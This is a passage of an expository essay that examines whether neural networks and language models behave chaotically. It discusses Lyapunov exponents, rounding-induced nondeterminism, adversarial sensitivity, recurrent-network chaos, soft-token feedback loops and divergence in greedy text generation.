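In a layer of finite width the averages fluctuate, so the growth factor differs from layer to layer. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, gives an example in which each layer multiplies a quantity by either 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks doesn't change, but a typical network loses about 1% every two layers, because 1.1 × 0.9 is 0.99. The weights must therefore be slightly larger than the theory for infinitely wide networks suggests to keep the typical distance constant. For tanh networks with σ_b² = 0.05, Caesar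 calculates that σ_w² has to rise by about 8/N for layers of N units. That is 0.12 for 64 units, and simulations gave 0.14. This small correction has a large effect in a deep network. The typical squared gradient fell to 8% of its value over 96 layers at the uncorrected border, compared with 83% at the corrected one. The same variances can also put a wide network in the chaotic phase and a narrow one in the ordered phase.

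These results describe methods of drawing random weights, in the limit of great depth, rather than trained networks. Schoenholz and colleagues also restricted their theory to fully connected layers and to activation functions that level off, which leaves out many networks in use.

### What training does to the amplification

Storm and colleagues measured finite-time exponents after training. In one experiment, they trained small networks to tell whether a point in a plane lies inside a circle. Amplification was strongest in a narrow ridge along the edge of the circle, where a slight shift has to change the answer. Adding layers raised the total amplification on the ridge only until it was enough to turn the usual gap between neighbouring examples on opposite sides of the edge into an output difference of about 1, which is all the task requires. In a chaotic system, by contrast, more steps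 always mean more growth of a sufficiently small error.

Storm and colleagues also found that training moved the exponents towards zero, whether a network started slightly below the border, on it or slightly above it. The exponents ended up spread around zero, positive for some inputs and negative for others. A network for handwritten digits showed the same pattern as the circle. Typical examples of a digit had very small or negative exponents, so small changes to them made little difference. Ambiguous examples had large exponents, and the network made more mistakes on them. But the ridges faded in wide networks, which seem to separate the classes in another way.

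Farid took similar measurements on Pythia, a family of open language models with published snapshots from different stages of training. In the 12-layer model, Λ for the whole stack rose from 0.45 before training to 0.58 after it, which means the network's largest amplification factor rose from about 220 to about 1,050. Part of this is because the numbers get larger from layer to layer. Individual layers changed far more. If the direction each layer stretched most had also been the one the next layer stretched most, the total factor after training would have been in the tens of trillions.

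The combined stretch was much smaller than the product of the layers' separate factors because the directions each layer stretched most did not line up. Suppose one layer triples a change to the first of two numbers and leaves the second alone, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they stretch any change by a factor of 3. If both layers tripled the same number, the factor would reach 9. Farid used small models and only eight short prompts, so larger models may behave differently.

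Liu, Akashi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Chaotic Dynamics as Deep Neural Networks*, measured finite-time exponents in other trained networks, including the image classifier ResNet50 and the language model BERT, and described an "expansion property". Expansion is a better word for these results than chaos. Farid also mentions the sensitive dependence that Jaca and colleagues report in language models, but those models were writing out their reasoning, which takes many passes through the network.

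### Rounding errors

Two people who give a network exactly the same input may get slightly different outputs. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in BF16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The next number after 1 that BF16 can store is 1.0078. If a computer adds 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, it gets 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 1 and 0.0016 first, the result rounds down to 1, and when it then adds 0.0027, the result rounds down to 1 again.

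The order of addition can vary because companies process many users' requests together in batches. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that programs on graphics processors split long sums differently depending on the size of the batch. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which found that a typical forward pass contains no additions whose order depends on which part of the processor finishes first. Answers vary mainly because the number of other people using the service varies. Engineers can remove this variation with programs that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that software for running language models has begun to adopt them. The computation is therefore deterministic once its details are settled, and the output changes only when the computer carries out a slightly different computation.

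Usually these differences don't matter, but they can when two tokens are almost equally probable. Yuan and colleagues recorded one case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware set-up. On another, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% to 46.64% for "know". Such reversals became rare with 32-bit numbers. Across 12 set-ups, one model's accuracy on a mathematics exam had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points in BF16 and zero with 32-bit numbers.

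Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, argue that rounding makes language models chaotic. They made small changes to the numbers that encode a prompt in two models, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, and recorded how far the last layer's output moved. They divided this movement by the size of the change to get a condition number, and found three regimes. With 32-bit numbers, changes below roughly 10⁻¹⁰ usually had no effect because they disappeared in the rounding. Slightly larger changes caused sudden jumps, with condition numbers above a million. Much larger changes, such as 0.1, moved the output more in some directions than in others, as expected from the network's exact mathematics.

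They call the middle regime chaotic. Part of the evidence is that changes of 10⁻¹⁰ grew by similar factors in every direction, even in directions where the network's exact function is almost flat. A plausible reason is that once a change has altered a single rounding in an early layer, later layers amplify the rounding error, which is unrelated to the direction of the original change.

The huge condition numbers can come from small changes in the output. If the output changes by 10⁻⁴ when the input changes by 10⁻¹⁰, the condition number is a million. When Islam and colleagues increased the input change in tiny steps, the median step had no effect on the output. The largest total change in the output was between 0.0001 and 0.00034 in three of the four combinations of model and prompt collection, and 0.015 in the fourth. In the first three, the most probable token's lead over the runner-up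 stayed the same to four decimal places.

Islam and colleagues did see tokens flip, but near a tie they had constructed. They adjusted the encoding of "The capital of France is" until the top two tokens had almost equal scores, then tested a fine grid of changes no larger than 10⁻⁸. The top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points, in a pattern like television static. This shows that rounding can decide a tie. The same happens in digital kitchen scales, which are not chaotic but flicker between 200 and 201 grams when the weight is halfway between.

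The remedy Islam and colleagues used gives another reason for doubt. They averaged over many passes, adding a little random noise to the input. For the same prompt, the exact function's largest amplification factor was 615, and a single measurement with tiny changes gave more than 900. With averaging, the estimate fell to about 600 within ten passes and stayed there. So the network computes a smooth function with a stable degree of sensitivity, and rounding adds noise to the measurement. Over the model's 32 layers, 615 works out to a factor of about 1.22 per layer, close to the rate in the invented example.

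The word "chaotic" is therefore unjustified. Islam and colleagues correctly point out that higher precision moves the middle regime to smaller changes without removing it. But the number of layers is fixed, so higher precision should also permanently reduce the error in the output. Moving from 32-bit to 64-bit numbers makes rounding errors about 500 million times smaller. In a chaotic system, the same improvement would only delay the failure of a forecast. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains why systems of cooperating AI agents fail or give inconsistent results in 23% to 31% of tasks in other studies, but they ran no experiments with such systems.

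### Adversarial inputs

An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. The change to a picture can be too small for a person to see and still make the network mislabel it. This looks like sensitive dependence, but it doesn't require many steps and can happen in a single layer.

Suppose a unit adds up the brightness of 10,000 pixels, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1. Changing every pixel by 0.01 changes each term by 0.001. If the changes go up or down at random, they mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.1. If an attacker brightens every pixel with a positive weight and darkens every pixel with a negative one, the changes add up and the total moves by 10. The attack moves the total 100 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does, purely because of its direction.

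Depth can add to this. For each input, the whole network stretches changes most in one direction, and an attacker can look for that direction or one nearly as good. In the Llama example, with its 4,096 directions, a random change typically has only about 1/64 of its length along the most sensitive one, which reduces the factor of 615 to about 10. In a chaotic system, the most unstable direction eventually dominates almost any error. A forward pass ends too soon for that, so the choice of direction matters much more. Attackers commonly use gradients to predict how the output will respond to a small change, so adversarial inputs are possible partly because that response is predictable.

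Finite-time exponents are still useful for measuring how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input. Storm and colleagues followed an attack that gradually turned an image of a handwritten 9 into one the network classified as a 4. The exponent was small at first, rose as the image approached the boundary between the two digits, and fell again on the other side. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) describes training that penalises large exponents, which made networks for simple two-dimensional tasks more robust to adversarial attacks.

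Newhouse and colleagues compared two image classifiers that were both about 45% accurate on unaltered pictures. The first had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the second had one of 7,618.8. The first kept more of its accuracy as adversarial attacks grew stronger, but they trained the two by different methods, so the bound may not account for the whole difference.

It is less clear whether depth makes networks more vulnerable. Kent (2022), in *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness*, found that susceptibility to attack grew significantly with depth, whereas Storm and colleagues found that the amplification at the boundary leveled off. The two studies used different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

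Engineers also can't simply remove all sensitivity, because a network that tells a 4 from a 9 has to respond strongly to some small differences. When Newhouse and colleagues kept a language model's sensitivity bound below 10, its accuracy was 21%, compared with 39% for the ordinary model.

### Predictable by running, unreliable by analogy

Anyone who has the weights and the input can compute the output exactly, down to the last bit if they also fix the number format and the order of additions. Predicting the output from what the network did with a similar input is harder. Suppose a hospital has tested a network on a thousand scans and wants to know how it will handle a new patient's scan that resembles several of them. The earlier results are probably a good guide if the new scan is typical, but they may be no guide at all if it is near a decision boundary or somebody has tampered with it.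 The finite-time exponent can help distinguish these cases, since the network for handwritten digits made more mistakes where the exponent was large.

Neither running the network nor measuring its sensitivity explains the output. A map of Storm's ridges shows where a network's boundary between 4 and 9 lies, but not which features of the pen strokes determine its position. Sensitive networks can also be easy to understand. Unit A in the small network at the beginning switches from 0 to 1 as its total passes zero, so its amplification has no limit at that point, yet a short rule explains everything it does. A single unit that multiplied its input by 9,100 would be as sensitive as the 50-layer example and also easy to understand.

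## Recurrent networks and networks fed their own continuous output

A loop can be chaotic even though a single pass through the same network can't, because the loop applies one rule to its own state endlessly. A network with two units shows this. Let the state be a number x between 0 and 1. One unit outputs x, the other outputs x − 0.5 or zero, whichever is larger, and the next state is twice the first output minus four times the second. From 0.3 the state goes to 0.6, then 0.8, then 0.4. A single pass only doubles the gap between two nearby states on the same side of 0.5. The loop repeats that pass indefinitely, so it iterates the tent map from Knill's proof and has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2.

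Repeating a computation on its own output can produce chaos, but doesn't always. When units A, B and C fed their output back to x4, the output only alternated between 1 and 0, because a state with two possible values soon has to repeat. Chaos requires a state that varies continuously, or at least as finely as a computer's numbers allow.

### Random recurrent networks

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers showed in *Chaos in random neural networks* (1988) that large recurrent networks with random weights become chaotic once their connections are strong enough. In their model, the total input hᵢ to unit i changes continuously:

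τ × dhᵢ/dt = −hᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ × tanh(hⱼ)

Here τ sets the time scale, and Jᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i. The term −hᵢ is a leak that pulls each unit back towards zero. The weights come from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation g/√N, where N is the number of units and g is the gain.

In the limit of infinitely many units, all activity dies out when g is below 1 and continues forever, chaotically, when g is above 1. The threshold is 1 because tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1 near zero, so the connections can amplify some patterns of weak activity at a rate of up to g, while the leak removes them at a rate of 1. When g is above 1, some patterns grow until tanh levels off, which keeps the activity bounded. Poole and colleagues found the same threshold in feedforward tanh networks without constants, where a weight variance of 1 separates order from chaos.

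Just above the critical gain, the chaos is weak. *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks* (Engelken, Wolf and Abbott, 2020) gives the largest exponent there as roughly (g − 1)²/2 per unit of τ. At g = 1.2 that is 0.02, so a small difference takes about 50τ to grow by a factor of 2.7. The critical gain depends on how the units respond to their input. According to *Transition to chaos in random neuronal networks* (2015), large networks are chaotic at every gain if the response curve is sharp enough.

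Physicists derived these results without following any particular network. They used dynamic mean-field theory, which treats the combined input to a typical unit as a random signal and finds the statistics that would stay the same after the signal passes through the network. *Statistical field theory for neural networks* (2019) describes the 1988 model as solvable, because the theory yields both the point where chaos begins and the Lyapunov exponent beyond it. The theory explains why these networks are chaotic, but it can't predict the activity of a particular unit far into the future.

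### What input and training do to the chaos

A network with N units has N Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent way in which small differences can grow or shrink. Engelken and colleagues calculated all of them and used them to estimate the dimension of the set on which the chaotic motion settles. In networks of 1,000 units, this dimension stayed below 100, even though the units' activity was almost uncorrelated.

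Those networks ran without input, whereas a recurrent network in use usually receives a stream of data. When Engelken and colleagues fed every unit a fluctuating signal, the largest Lyapunov exponent fell as the signal got stronger, and a strong enough signal ended the chaos. Copies of the network that started in different states then converged on the same activity, because the input determined that activity. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (2023) derives a critical share of units that must receive the input before the chaos can end. Below that share, even a very strong signal leaves the network chaotic.

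Training can also remove chaos. Engelken and colleagues started with a random network at g = 1.5, well inside the chaotic range, and trained it to output a sine wave. Afterwards the network followed a closed orbit, and its largest exponent was zero. This is normal for a steady oscillation, because a small push along the orbit shifts the network's timing by an amount that neither grows nor shrinks. In a second task, where a pulse had to set off an oscillation of changing frequency, the size of the exponents depended on the training method. So the 1988 result describes untrained networks, and their chaos is poor evidence about trained ones.

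### A language model that reads its own averages

Language models usually feed back one chosen token at a time, but some recent methods feed back a continuous output instead. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds back an average of the tokens the model considers likely. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) studies such a loop in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from three openly available families, Qwen2.5, OLMo-2 and Llama-3.

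A model represents each token by a list of numbers called its embedding, which has 896 entries in the smallest model. In Jones's loop the model reads a fixed prompt followed by a single slot that holds such a list, x. It then computes a probability for each of its 151,936 possible next tokens. If it gave "it" 70% and "there" 30%, the new content of the slot would be 0.7 times the embedding of "it" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "there". This average is the soft token. It overwrites the old one, so the text that the model reads never gets longer. As a formula, the map is

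F(x) = Eᵀ softmax(z(x)/T)

where z(x) is the list of scores the model gives the tokens, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. T is the temperature, which makes the probabilities more even as it rises. Multiplying by Eᵀ, the table of embeddings, takes the weighted average. An average of embeddings can't lie outside the region that the embeddings span, so the motion is bounded, and the same smooth rule applies at every step. The objections to calling a forward pass chaotic therefore don't apply.

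Jones varied the temperature and the steering strength, which scales a fixed vector added to the model's internal state halfway through each pass. The main vector was the average difference between the model's internal states on eight philosophical sentences and on eight neutral ones. The chaos depended little on the vector's meaning. In one comparison, steering with the philosophy vector made 6.8% of the tested settings chaotic, while three random vectors of the same length made 7.6% to 12.5% of them chaotic. Eleven of fourteen models also became chaotic at some temperatures without steering.

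The derivative of the map shows how a small change in x grows in one step. For models that use the same embeddings to read and write tokens, it is

DF(x) = (1/T) × Σₚ × J(x)

J(x) is the response of the network's final internal state to a change in x. Σₚ is the covariance of the embeddings under the model's probabilities, and it is large when the probability is spread over several tokens with very different embeddings. With two candidate tokens of probability p and 1 − p, Σₚ is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when they are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has 99%. The same small change in the network's final state therefore moves the soft token about 25 times as far in the first case as in the second.

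This formula explains where chaos can occur. At very high temperatures, 1/T is so small that every difference shrinks. At very low temperatures, the leading token usually takes almost all the probability, Σₚ vanishes faster than 1/T grows, and the loop repeats itself. In four long series of runs without steering, Jones found chaos only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9. The formula also helps explain the chaos under steering, which arose mainly because steering divided the probability among competing tokens. In chaotic cases, the step from internal state to soft token amplified differences about 13 times as much as in nearly unsteered cases at the same temperature, while the network's own contribution hardly changed.

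### How much of it is chaotic

In one scan, Jones divided a small region of the smallest model's settings into a grid of 512 by 512 cells, each a combination of temperature and steering strength. For each cell, Jones let the loop settle for 300 steps, then measured it for another 300 alongside a copy that started a millionth away. Jones counted a cell as chaotic if the exponent was above 0.001 and the state didn't repeat with a period of up to 32 steps. By this test, 30.1% of the cells were chaotic.

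Some of them only looked chaotic for a while. When Jones followed a random sample of 192 for 100,000 steps, 49 ended up in a repeating cycle, which suggests that the share that stays chaotic is closer to 22%. The share also varies a lot between models and regions. In one region scanned in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 20.8% of cells were chaotic, whereas Qwen2.5-72B had just six confirmed chaotic cells out of 1,024.

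The most probable token at each step shows the loop's behaviour. In one periodic region these tokens spell "is it is it" endlessly, and in another they spell "The existence" in paragraph after paragraph. At one chaotic setting, paragraphs reading "The question" and "The existence" appear in irregular order. The same settings can also produce either of two repeating texts, depending on the starting state.

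### Forecasts and proofs about the loop

As its growth rate increases, the logistic map goes from a steady value to a cycle of two values, then four, then eight, and so on until it becomes chaotic. The intervals between doublings shrink by a ratio that approaches 4.6692, Feigenbaum's constant, which is the same for a wide class of maps. Jones found such a cascade in the language model. As the steering strength changed, the three-step cycle "The existence" doubled nine times, the last time from 768 steps to 1,536, and the final ratio between intervals was 4.6688. A system with 896 dimensions can behave this simply because, over a full cycle, differences shrink almost to nothing in every direction but one.

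Jones also forecast how long the loop would linger in certain states. A stable cycle can disappear when a change of settings makes it merge with an unstable one. Just past that point, the loop still slows down where the cycle used to be. Near the vanished cycle, its position u along the critical direction changes approximately as

u_next = u + aε + bu²

where ε is the distance of the steering strength from the merging point, and a and b come from the network's derivatives. No step involves fitting the formula to observed passages. At ε = 0.00001 it predicts that crossing the slow stretch takes 71 rounds of the cycle, and the model took 71.

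For a stricter test, Jones wrote down forecasts for four other merging points before running the trajectories. A smooth version of the formula came within one round of the measured time in 42 of 48 cases. The six misses all occurred at one of the four points, where the real passages were 3% to 5% shorter than predicted. The smooth version was the secondary forecast in the first half of the test and became the main one only after the step-by-step version failed once, so the score slightly overstates its success. It is still a strong result for a two-coefficient formula that approximates a network with half a billion parameters.

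Jones proved that the full 24-layer model has an attracting cycle of eight steps at one setting and coexisting attracting cycles of two and three steps at another. The proofs use interval arithmetic, which accounts for rounding errors by computing with ranges guaranteed to contain the exact value. They guarantee attraction only from extremely close starting points, such as those within 2⁻⁶⁸¹ of a point on the two-step cycle. There is no such proof of chaos, and the evidence for it comes from long but finite runs.

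### Rounding errors in a loop

Rounding matters far more when a network is fed its own output than in a single pass. Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 periodic loops of the smallest model twice each in 64-bit numbers, changing only how the computer grouped each loop with other requests. This altered only the order of some additions. The two runs produced different text in 173 of the chaotic loops and 7 of the periodic ones. When the grouping stayed the same, both runs were identical to the last bit.

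The chaotic runs separated at about the time their Lyapunov exponents implied. With an exponent of 0.3 per step, an error of 10⁻¹⁶ reaches 1% after about 107 steps. More digits would only delay the separation, but high precision makes the contrast between the chaotic and periodic runs visible. In the BF16 format, runs separated within a step or two at almost every setting, including the periodic ones.

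It is less clear that chaos affects the answers people get. With Soft Thinking, a 7-billion-parameter model gave different answers to 21% of 256 school mathematics problems when Jones changed the batch size from 16 to 8. But the figure was 17.6% when the model fed back only its most probable token, so continuous feedback may not be the cause. In three stronger reasoning models, nearly all the changed answers were to problems on which the model had reached its length limit.

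### How far these results reach

Jones's map differs from ordinary text generation in two ways. The loop keeps overwriting one slot, while a chatbot's text grows with every token. The soft token also preserves small differences in all the probabilities, whereas a chatbot picks one token and discards the alternatives. Jones therefore doesn't claim that ordinary sampled generation is chaotic in this sense. Continuous loops aren't always chaotic. In Huginn, a model that applies one block of layers repeatedly to its internal state, Jones found settling and oscillation but no chaos.

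Researchers can also mistake a property of the loop for a property of the model. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure*, arranged tokens in a ring and had a model repeatedly replace each one on the basis of its neighbours. The ring froze abruptly below a temperature that could be measured to three decimal places. The freezing turned out to be an effect of the procedure. At low temperatures the model kept filling the ring with line breaks, and adding one special token at the start of its input largely stopped this. Vera Zúñiga's remedy is to change the model while holding the loop fixed, then do the reverse, and see which measurements change.

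By that standard, Jones's results are mixed. Feigenbaum's constant contains no information about language models, since the logistic map has the same constant. Chaos also appeared with all 19 prompts Jones tried, three of which were random numbers with no text. But the amount of chaos and the settings at which it appears depend on the model.

### Explaining a trained recurrent network

Recurrent networks are a good test of whether chaos causes opacity, because some stable ones were also black boxes. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) set out to explain such networks by their fixed points, the states in which a network stays if nothing disturbs it. Near a fixed point, the network behaves almost like a linear system, which mathematicians can analyse completely.

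To find these points, they defined

q(x) = ½ × |F(x)|²

where F(x) is the velocity of the network in state x. A fixed point has q = 0, and a slow point, where the state barely moves, has a very small q. Starting from states that the network visited during its task, a computer program adjusted x to make q as small as possible. This finds unstable fixed points too, which nobody would find by running the network, because it moves away from them.

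One network had 1,000 units and was trained to store three bits. Each of its three inputs occasionally sent a pulse of +1 or −1, and the matching output had to hold that value until the next pulse. Sussillo and Barak found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and served as the memories, one for each combination of three bits. Another 16 were saddles, which attract the network's state from every direction except one, along which they send it towards one memory or another. The remaining two had no obvious use. To check that the saddles controlled the switching between memories, Sussillo and Barak sent pulses of gradually increasing strength. Stronger pulses brought the state closer to a saddle, until one was strong enough to carry it over to the other memory.

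A second network, with 200 units, could produce sine waves at any of 51 requested frequencies. For each frequency it had a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, and the linear approximation around that point gave almost exactly the right frequency, even though the network's state stayed far from the point. A third network had to output the average of the last two numbers it had received. It stored them as a position on a nearly flat surface of slow points, with one direction for each number.

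These are full explanations because they identify what the network's states represent and how it gets from one to the next. The pulse experiment also confirmed one of these explanations by intervention. Sussillo and Barak acknowledged that they had deliberately chosen simple tasks and did not know whether the method would work on harder ones. They also knew in advance what each network was supposed to do, which made the fixed points much easier to interpret.

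### What chaos puts out of reach

None of the three networks was chaotic while performing its task, yet all three were opaque until somebody looked for the right points. Jones's loop, by contrast, is chaotic at many settings, yet the analysis explains where the chaos comes from and how long the loop will stay near a vanished cycle. It doesn't explain J, the response of all 24 layers together. It is still unclear why "question" and "existence" are close candidates to follow "The" in this model, and that would be just as unclear if the model ran only once.

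Chaos does limit forecasting. In the models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, at the largest exponents without steering, an error of one millionth grows to full size within about 15 to 50 steps. Jones concludes that even a complete account of how a single pass works would not predict a long trajectory, because a description based on a few features omits nearly all the digits needed to forecast it. A summary of the state is therefore not enough to predict where the loop will be after 200 steps, although someone with the exact state can find out by running it.

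Some long forecasts are still possible. On one line of settings, Jones found 182 chaotic cells. In 65 of them, the most probable tokens repeated exactly for all 2,000 steps, while the underlying probabilities never repeated. An observer could have predicted that text indefinitely, but not the state. Even where the text is also unpredictable, a researcher can still work out why step 200 followed from step 199. This requires understanding one pass through the network, which the earlier passes make no easier or harder.

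## Text generated one token at a time

Unlike Jones's loop, ordinary text generation feeds back one chosen token, and that choice can erase a small disturbance or magnify it. Suppose a small disturbance changes the probabilities of "rain" and "snow" from 60% and 40% to 59% and 41%. A program that always takes the most probable token appends "rain" in both cases, so the next pass receives the same text. If the probabilities had started at 50.1% and 49.9%, the same disturbance would have made the program append "snow", and every later pass would have received the changed text.

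### Chance, rounding and sensitivity

Two runs from the same prompt can differ because the program picks tokens at random. At temperature T, a token with score z gets a probability proportional to e^(z/T). If there are only two possible tokens and their scores differ by 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27% at a temperature of 1, and 88% and 12% at 0.5. Always choosing the highest-scoring token is called greedy decoding, or generation at temperature zero. At higher temperatures, two runs soon diverge. If every step offered two tokens at 90% and 10%, the runs would agree on 20 tokens in a row only about 2% of the time. A program that reuses the same random numbers will reproduce the same text unless rounding differs.

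Runs can also differ because of rounding, just as single passes can. Rounding introduces a small difference, which may or may not grow. Only the growth, called sensitive dependence, resembles chaos.

Users of commercial services often can't separate these effects, because they can't turn the random choice off. Different wording in a chatbot's answers to the same question is therefore weak evidence of sensitivity. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes repeated tests of ten models, nine of which offered no control over temperature. DeepSeek's R1 accepts a temperature setting, but it has no effect, according to documentation quoted in *Wrong and More Confident* (2026).

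### The same prompt at temperature zero

Greedy decoding removes the random choice of token, but the same prompt can still produce different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which gave Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

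The cause was batching. When Thinking Machines Lab used programs that add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts came out identical. These programs are slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 to handle 1,000 requests in a test with a smaller model. They also give identical results only within one type of processor, although *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a method that works across types.

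More precise arithmetic also helps. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters on a mathematics test in 12 set-ups. Its texts diverged across the set-ups for over 90% of the problems in the BF16 format, but for only 2.2% with 32-bit numbers. On a harder exam, the length of its BF16 answers to the same problem had an average standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. The team's remedy, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It kept divergence below 3.4% and used 34% less memory than full 32-bit arithmetic.

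*Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and R, 2026) examined where such texts first diverge. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote up to 128 tokens in response to each prompt. Rerunning the same computation changed none of 60 texts, while processing four prompts together changed 104 of 150. Across three ways of altering the arithmetic, all 296 first divergences occurred at near ties. The leading token's score was never more than 0.375 above the next token's, and the median lead was 0.125, which corresponds to probabilities of 53% and 47% if only those two tokens are considered. Over all positions, the median lead was 3.12, or about 96% against 4%.

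Near ties are rare, but a long text contains many. According to *MarginGate* (2026), batching changes between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens, counting only positions before the texts diverge. At 1% per token, 63% of texts would contain a changed token within the first 100 tokens.

Khan and R found that recomputing only the near ties does not remove all the differences if the recomputation uses stored results. Programs store intermediate results for earlier tokens to save work, and these carry rounding differences too. When the recomputation read them, 58 of 100 texts still differed from the reference, compared with 61 without any checking. Rebuilding the stored results first removed every difference but took about seven passes per token instead of one.

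The user who gets "New York City" could not have predicted it, because the output depended on how many other people were using the service. But an engineer who knew the batch sizes could explain the split by replaying the run, finding the near tie and showing which change in rounding decided it. It is harder to explain why the model gave the two continuations almost equal probabilities, but that question concerns a single forward pass.

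### Nudging the prompt

Testing directly for sensitive dependence requires deliberately changing the starting state. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) added random changes of size 0.00025 to 0.0005 to the numbers that encode the prompt for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model with 28 layers. They then generated text greedily and compared the results.

Within a single pass, a difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed level through the middle layers and shrank in the last ones. In the middle layers, it was proportional to the original change, with a fitted power of 0.993 ± 0.007, where 1 means that doubling the change exactly doubles the difference. Very small changes were lost in the rounding. A second model, Phi-4-mini, showed the same pattern.

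Across the text, about 90% of pairs of runs followed one pattern. At first both runs chose the same tokens and differed only in the network's internal states. That difference often shrank, making the measured growth rate negative. Then one token flipped, and the distance between the runs jumped and soon levelled off. Jaca and colleagues tried to fit exponential curves to the distance before it levelled off, as one would for a chaotic system, but the fits were generally poor. They came to prefer counting the tokens before the first flip.

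They also limited how far back each token could attend. With a window of one token, no difference could spread and the texts never diverged. With very small windows, they diverged almost immediately. With medium windows, they stayed together again because the altered prompt left the window while the generated tokens still matched. The texts diverged again, after a delay, only when the window was large enough to keep the prompt inside it.

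Jaca and colleagues conclude that the model shows hallmarks of chaos and operates near the edge of chaos. Besides the diverging texts, they cite internal states that stay bounded and return near earlier states in patterns resembling those of the Lorenz system, a simplified weather model that is a standard example of chaos. They also estimate that the states occupy a fractal set with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, although the estimate depends on how they measure distance.

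The sensitivity is real, since a change of less than 0.0005 can replace the whole continuation. But the exponential fits are poor because of how the loop works, not just because of measurement problems. A token's state in one layer depends on its own state and those of earlier tokens in the layer below, so a hidden difference has to climb one layer each time it passes to a later token. In a 28-layer model, it reaches the top after at most 28 such moves. From there, it can affect the rest of the text only by changing which token the program picks. So while the tokens match, the difference goes through the same 28 layers of amplification however long the text is. In Jones's loop, the difference could compound because it went back to the bottom layer at every step.

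The window test fits this account. It shows that attention carries the difference forward, as Jaca and colleagues say, but it does not show that the difference is amplified from token to token. With medium windows, the texts stayed together for good once the altered prompt was out of view. In a chaotic loop, a difference that had already spread would have kept growing.

The evidence is also narrow. All the results on generated text come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters. The changes to the prompt were barely larger than the rounding noise of 16-bit arithmetic and their sizes varied only by a factor of two, so the experiment could not show how the delay depends on the size of the change.

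### Growing errors or near ties

How the time before two texts split depends on the size of the initial error would distinguish chaos from a series of near ties. In a chaotic system, making the error ten times smaller delays its growth to full size by a fixed number of steps. If texts split only at near ties, an error ten times smaller can tip only about a tenth as many of them, so the texts typically take ten times as long to split.

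Rounding errors provide a test, because their size depends on the number format. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured them at 32,640 positions in ordinary text, using a model with half a billion parameters. In the 16-bit format BF16, changing the batch size changed the most likely token at 320 positions. In FP16, another 16-bit format, the errors were one eighth the size and the most likely token changed at 45 positions, about a seventh as many. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were smaller again by a factor of about a thousand, and the most likely token never changed.

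The errors also hardly grew along the text. In the last tenth of the generated positions, they were 1.18 times as large as in the first tenth. Even a Lyapunov exponent of 0.05 per token would make an error grow about 150-fold over 100 tokens.

The figures from Yuan and colleagues support the same conclusion. A 32-bit number has 16 more binary digits of precision than a BF16 number, which makes rounding errors about 65,000 times smaller. With an exponent of 0.01 per token, this would delay a split by about 1,100 tokens, and longer answers would still diverge. In BF16, the model's answers differed in length by thousands of tokens between set-ups, but with 32-bit numbers almost none of them diverged.

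Khan and R also found that the share of texts that still matched fell steadily. When the model checked several guessed tokens in one pass, 32% of texts had split by token 64 and 60% by token 128. Had the risk per token stayed constant, 54% would have split by token 128. If errors had grown exponentially from the same tiny size, they would have become visible at around the same time, so few texts would have split early and many would have split together later.

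Farid notes that nobody has measured a Lyapunov exponent for text generation. It isn't clear what one would measure, because the exponent describes infinitely small differences and two different texts differ by at least one token. Two raindrops that land a centimetre apart on a mountain ridge can end up in different seas because of where the ridge is, even if nothing pushes them apart on the way down. Text generation reaches a small ridge of this kind roughly every hundred tokens, where a slight difference can lead to a different continuation.

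### Must a finite machine repeat itself?

Calling generated text chaotic is also open to an objection that needs no experiment. Chaotic motion never repeats, but a program that chooses greedily and reads only a fixed number of recent tokens must eventually repeat itself. The same window of tokens always leads to the same next token, so once a window recurs, the text repeats forever. A window must recur because the number of possible windows is finite. The model that Jaca and colleagues used has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, and they gave it a window of 3,096, which allows about 10 to the power 16,042 different windows.

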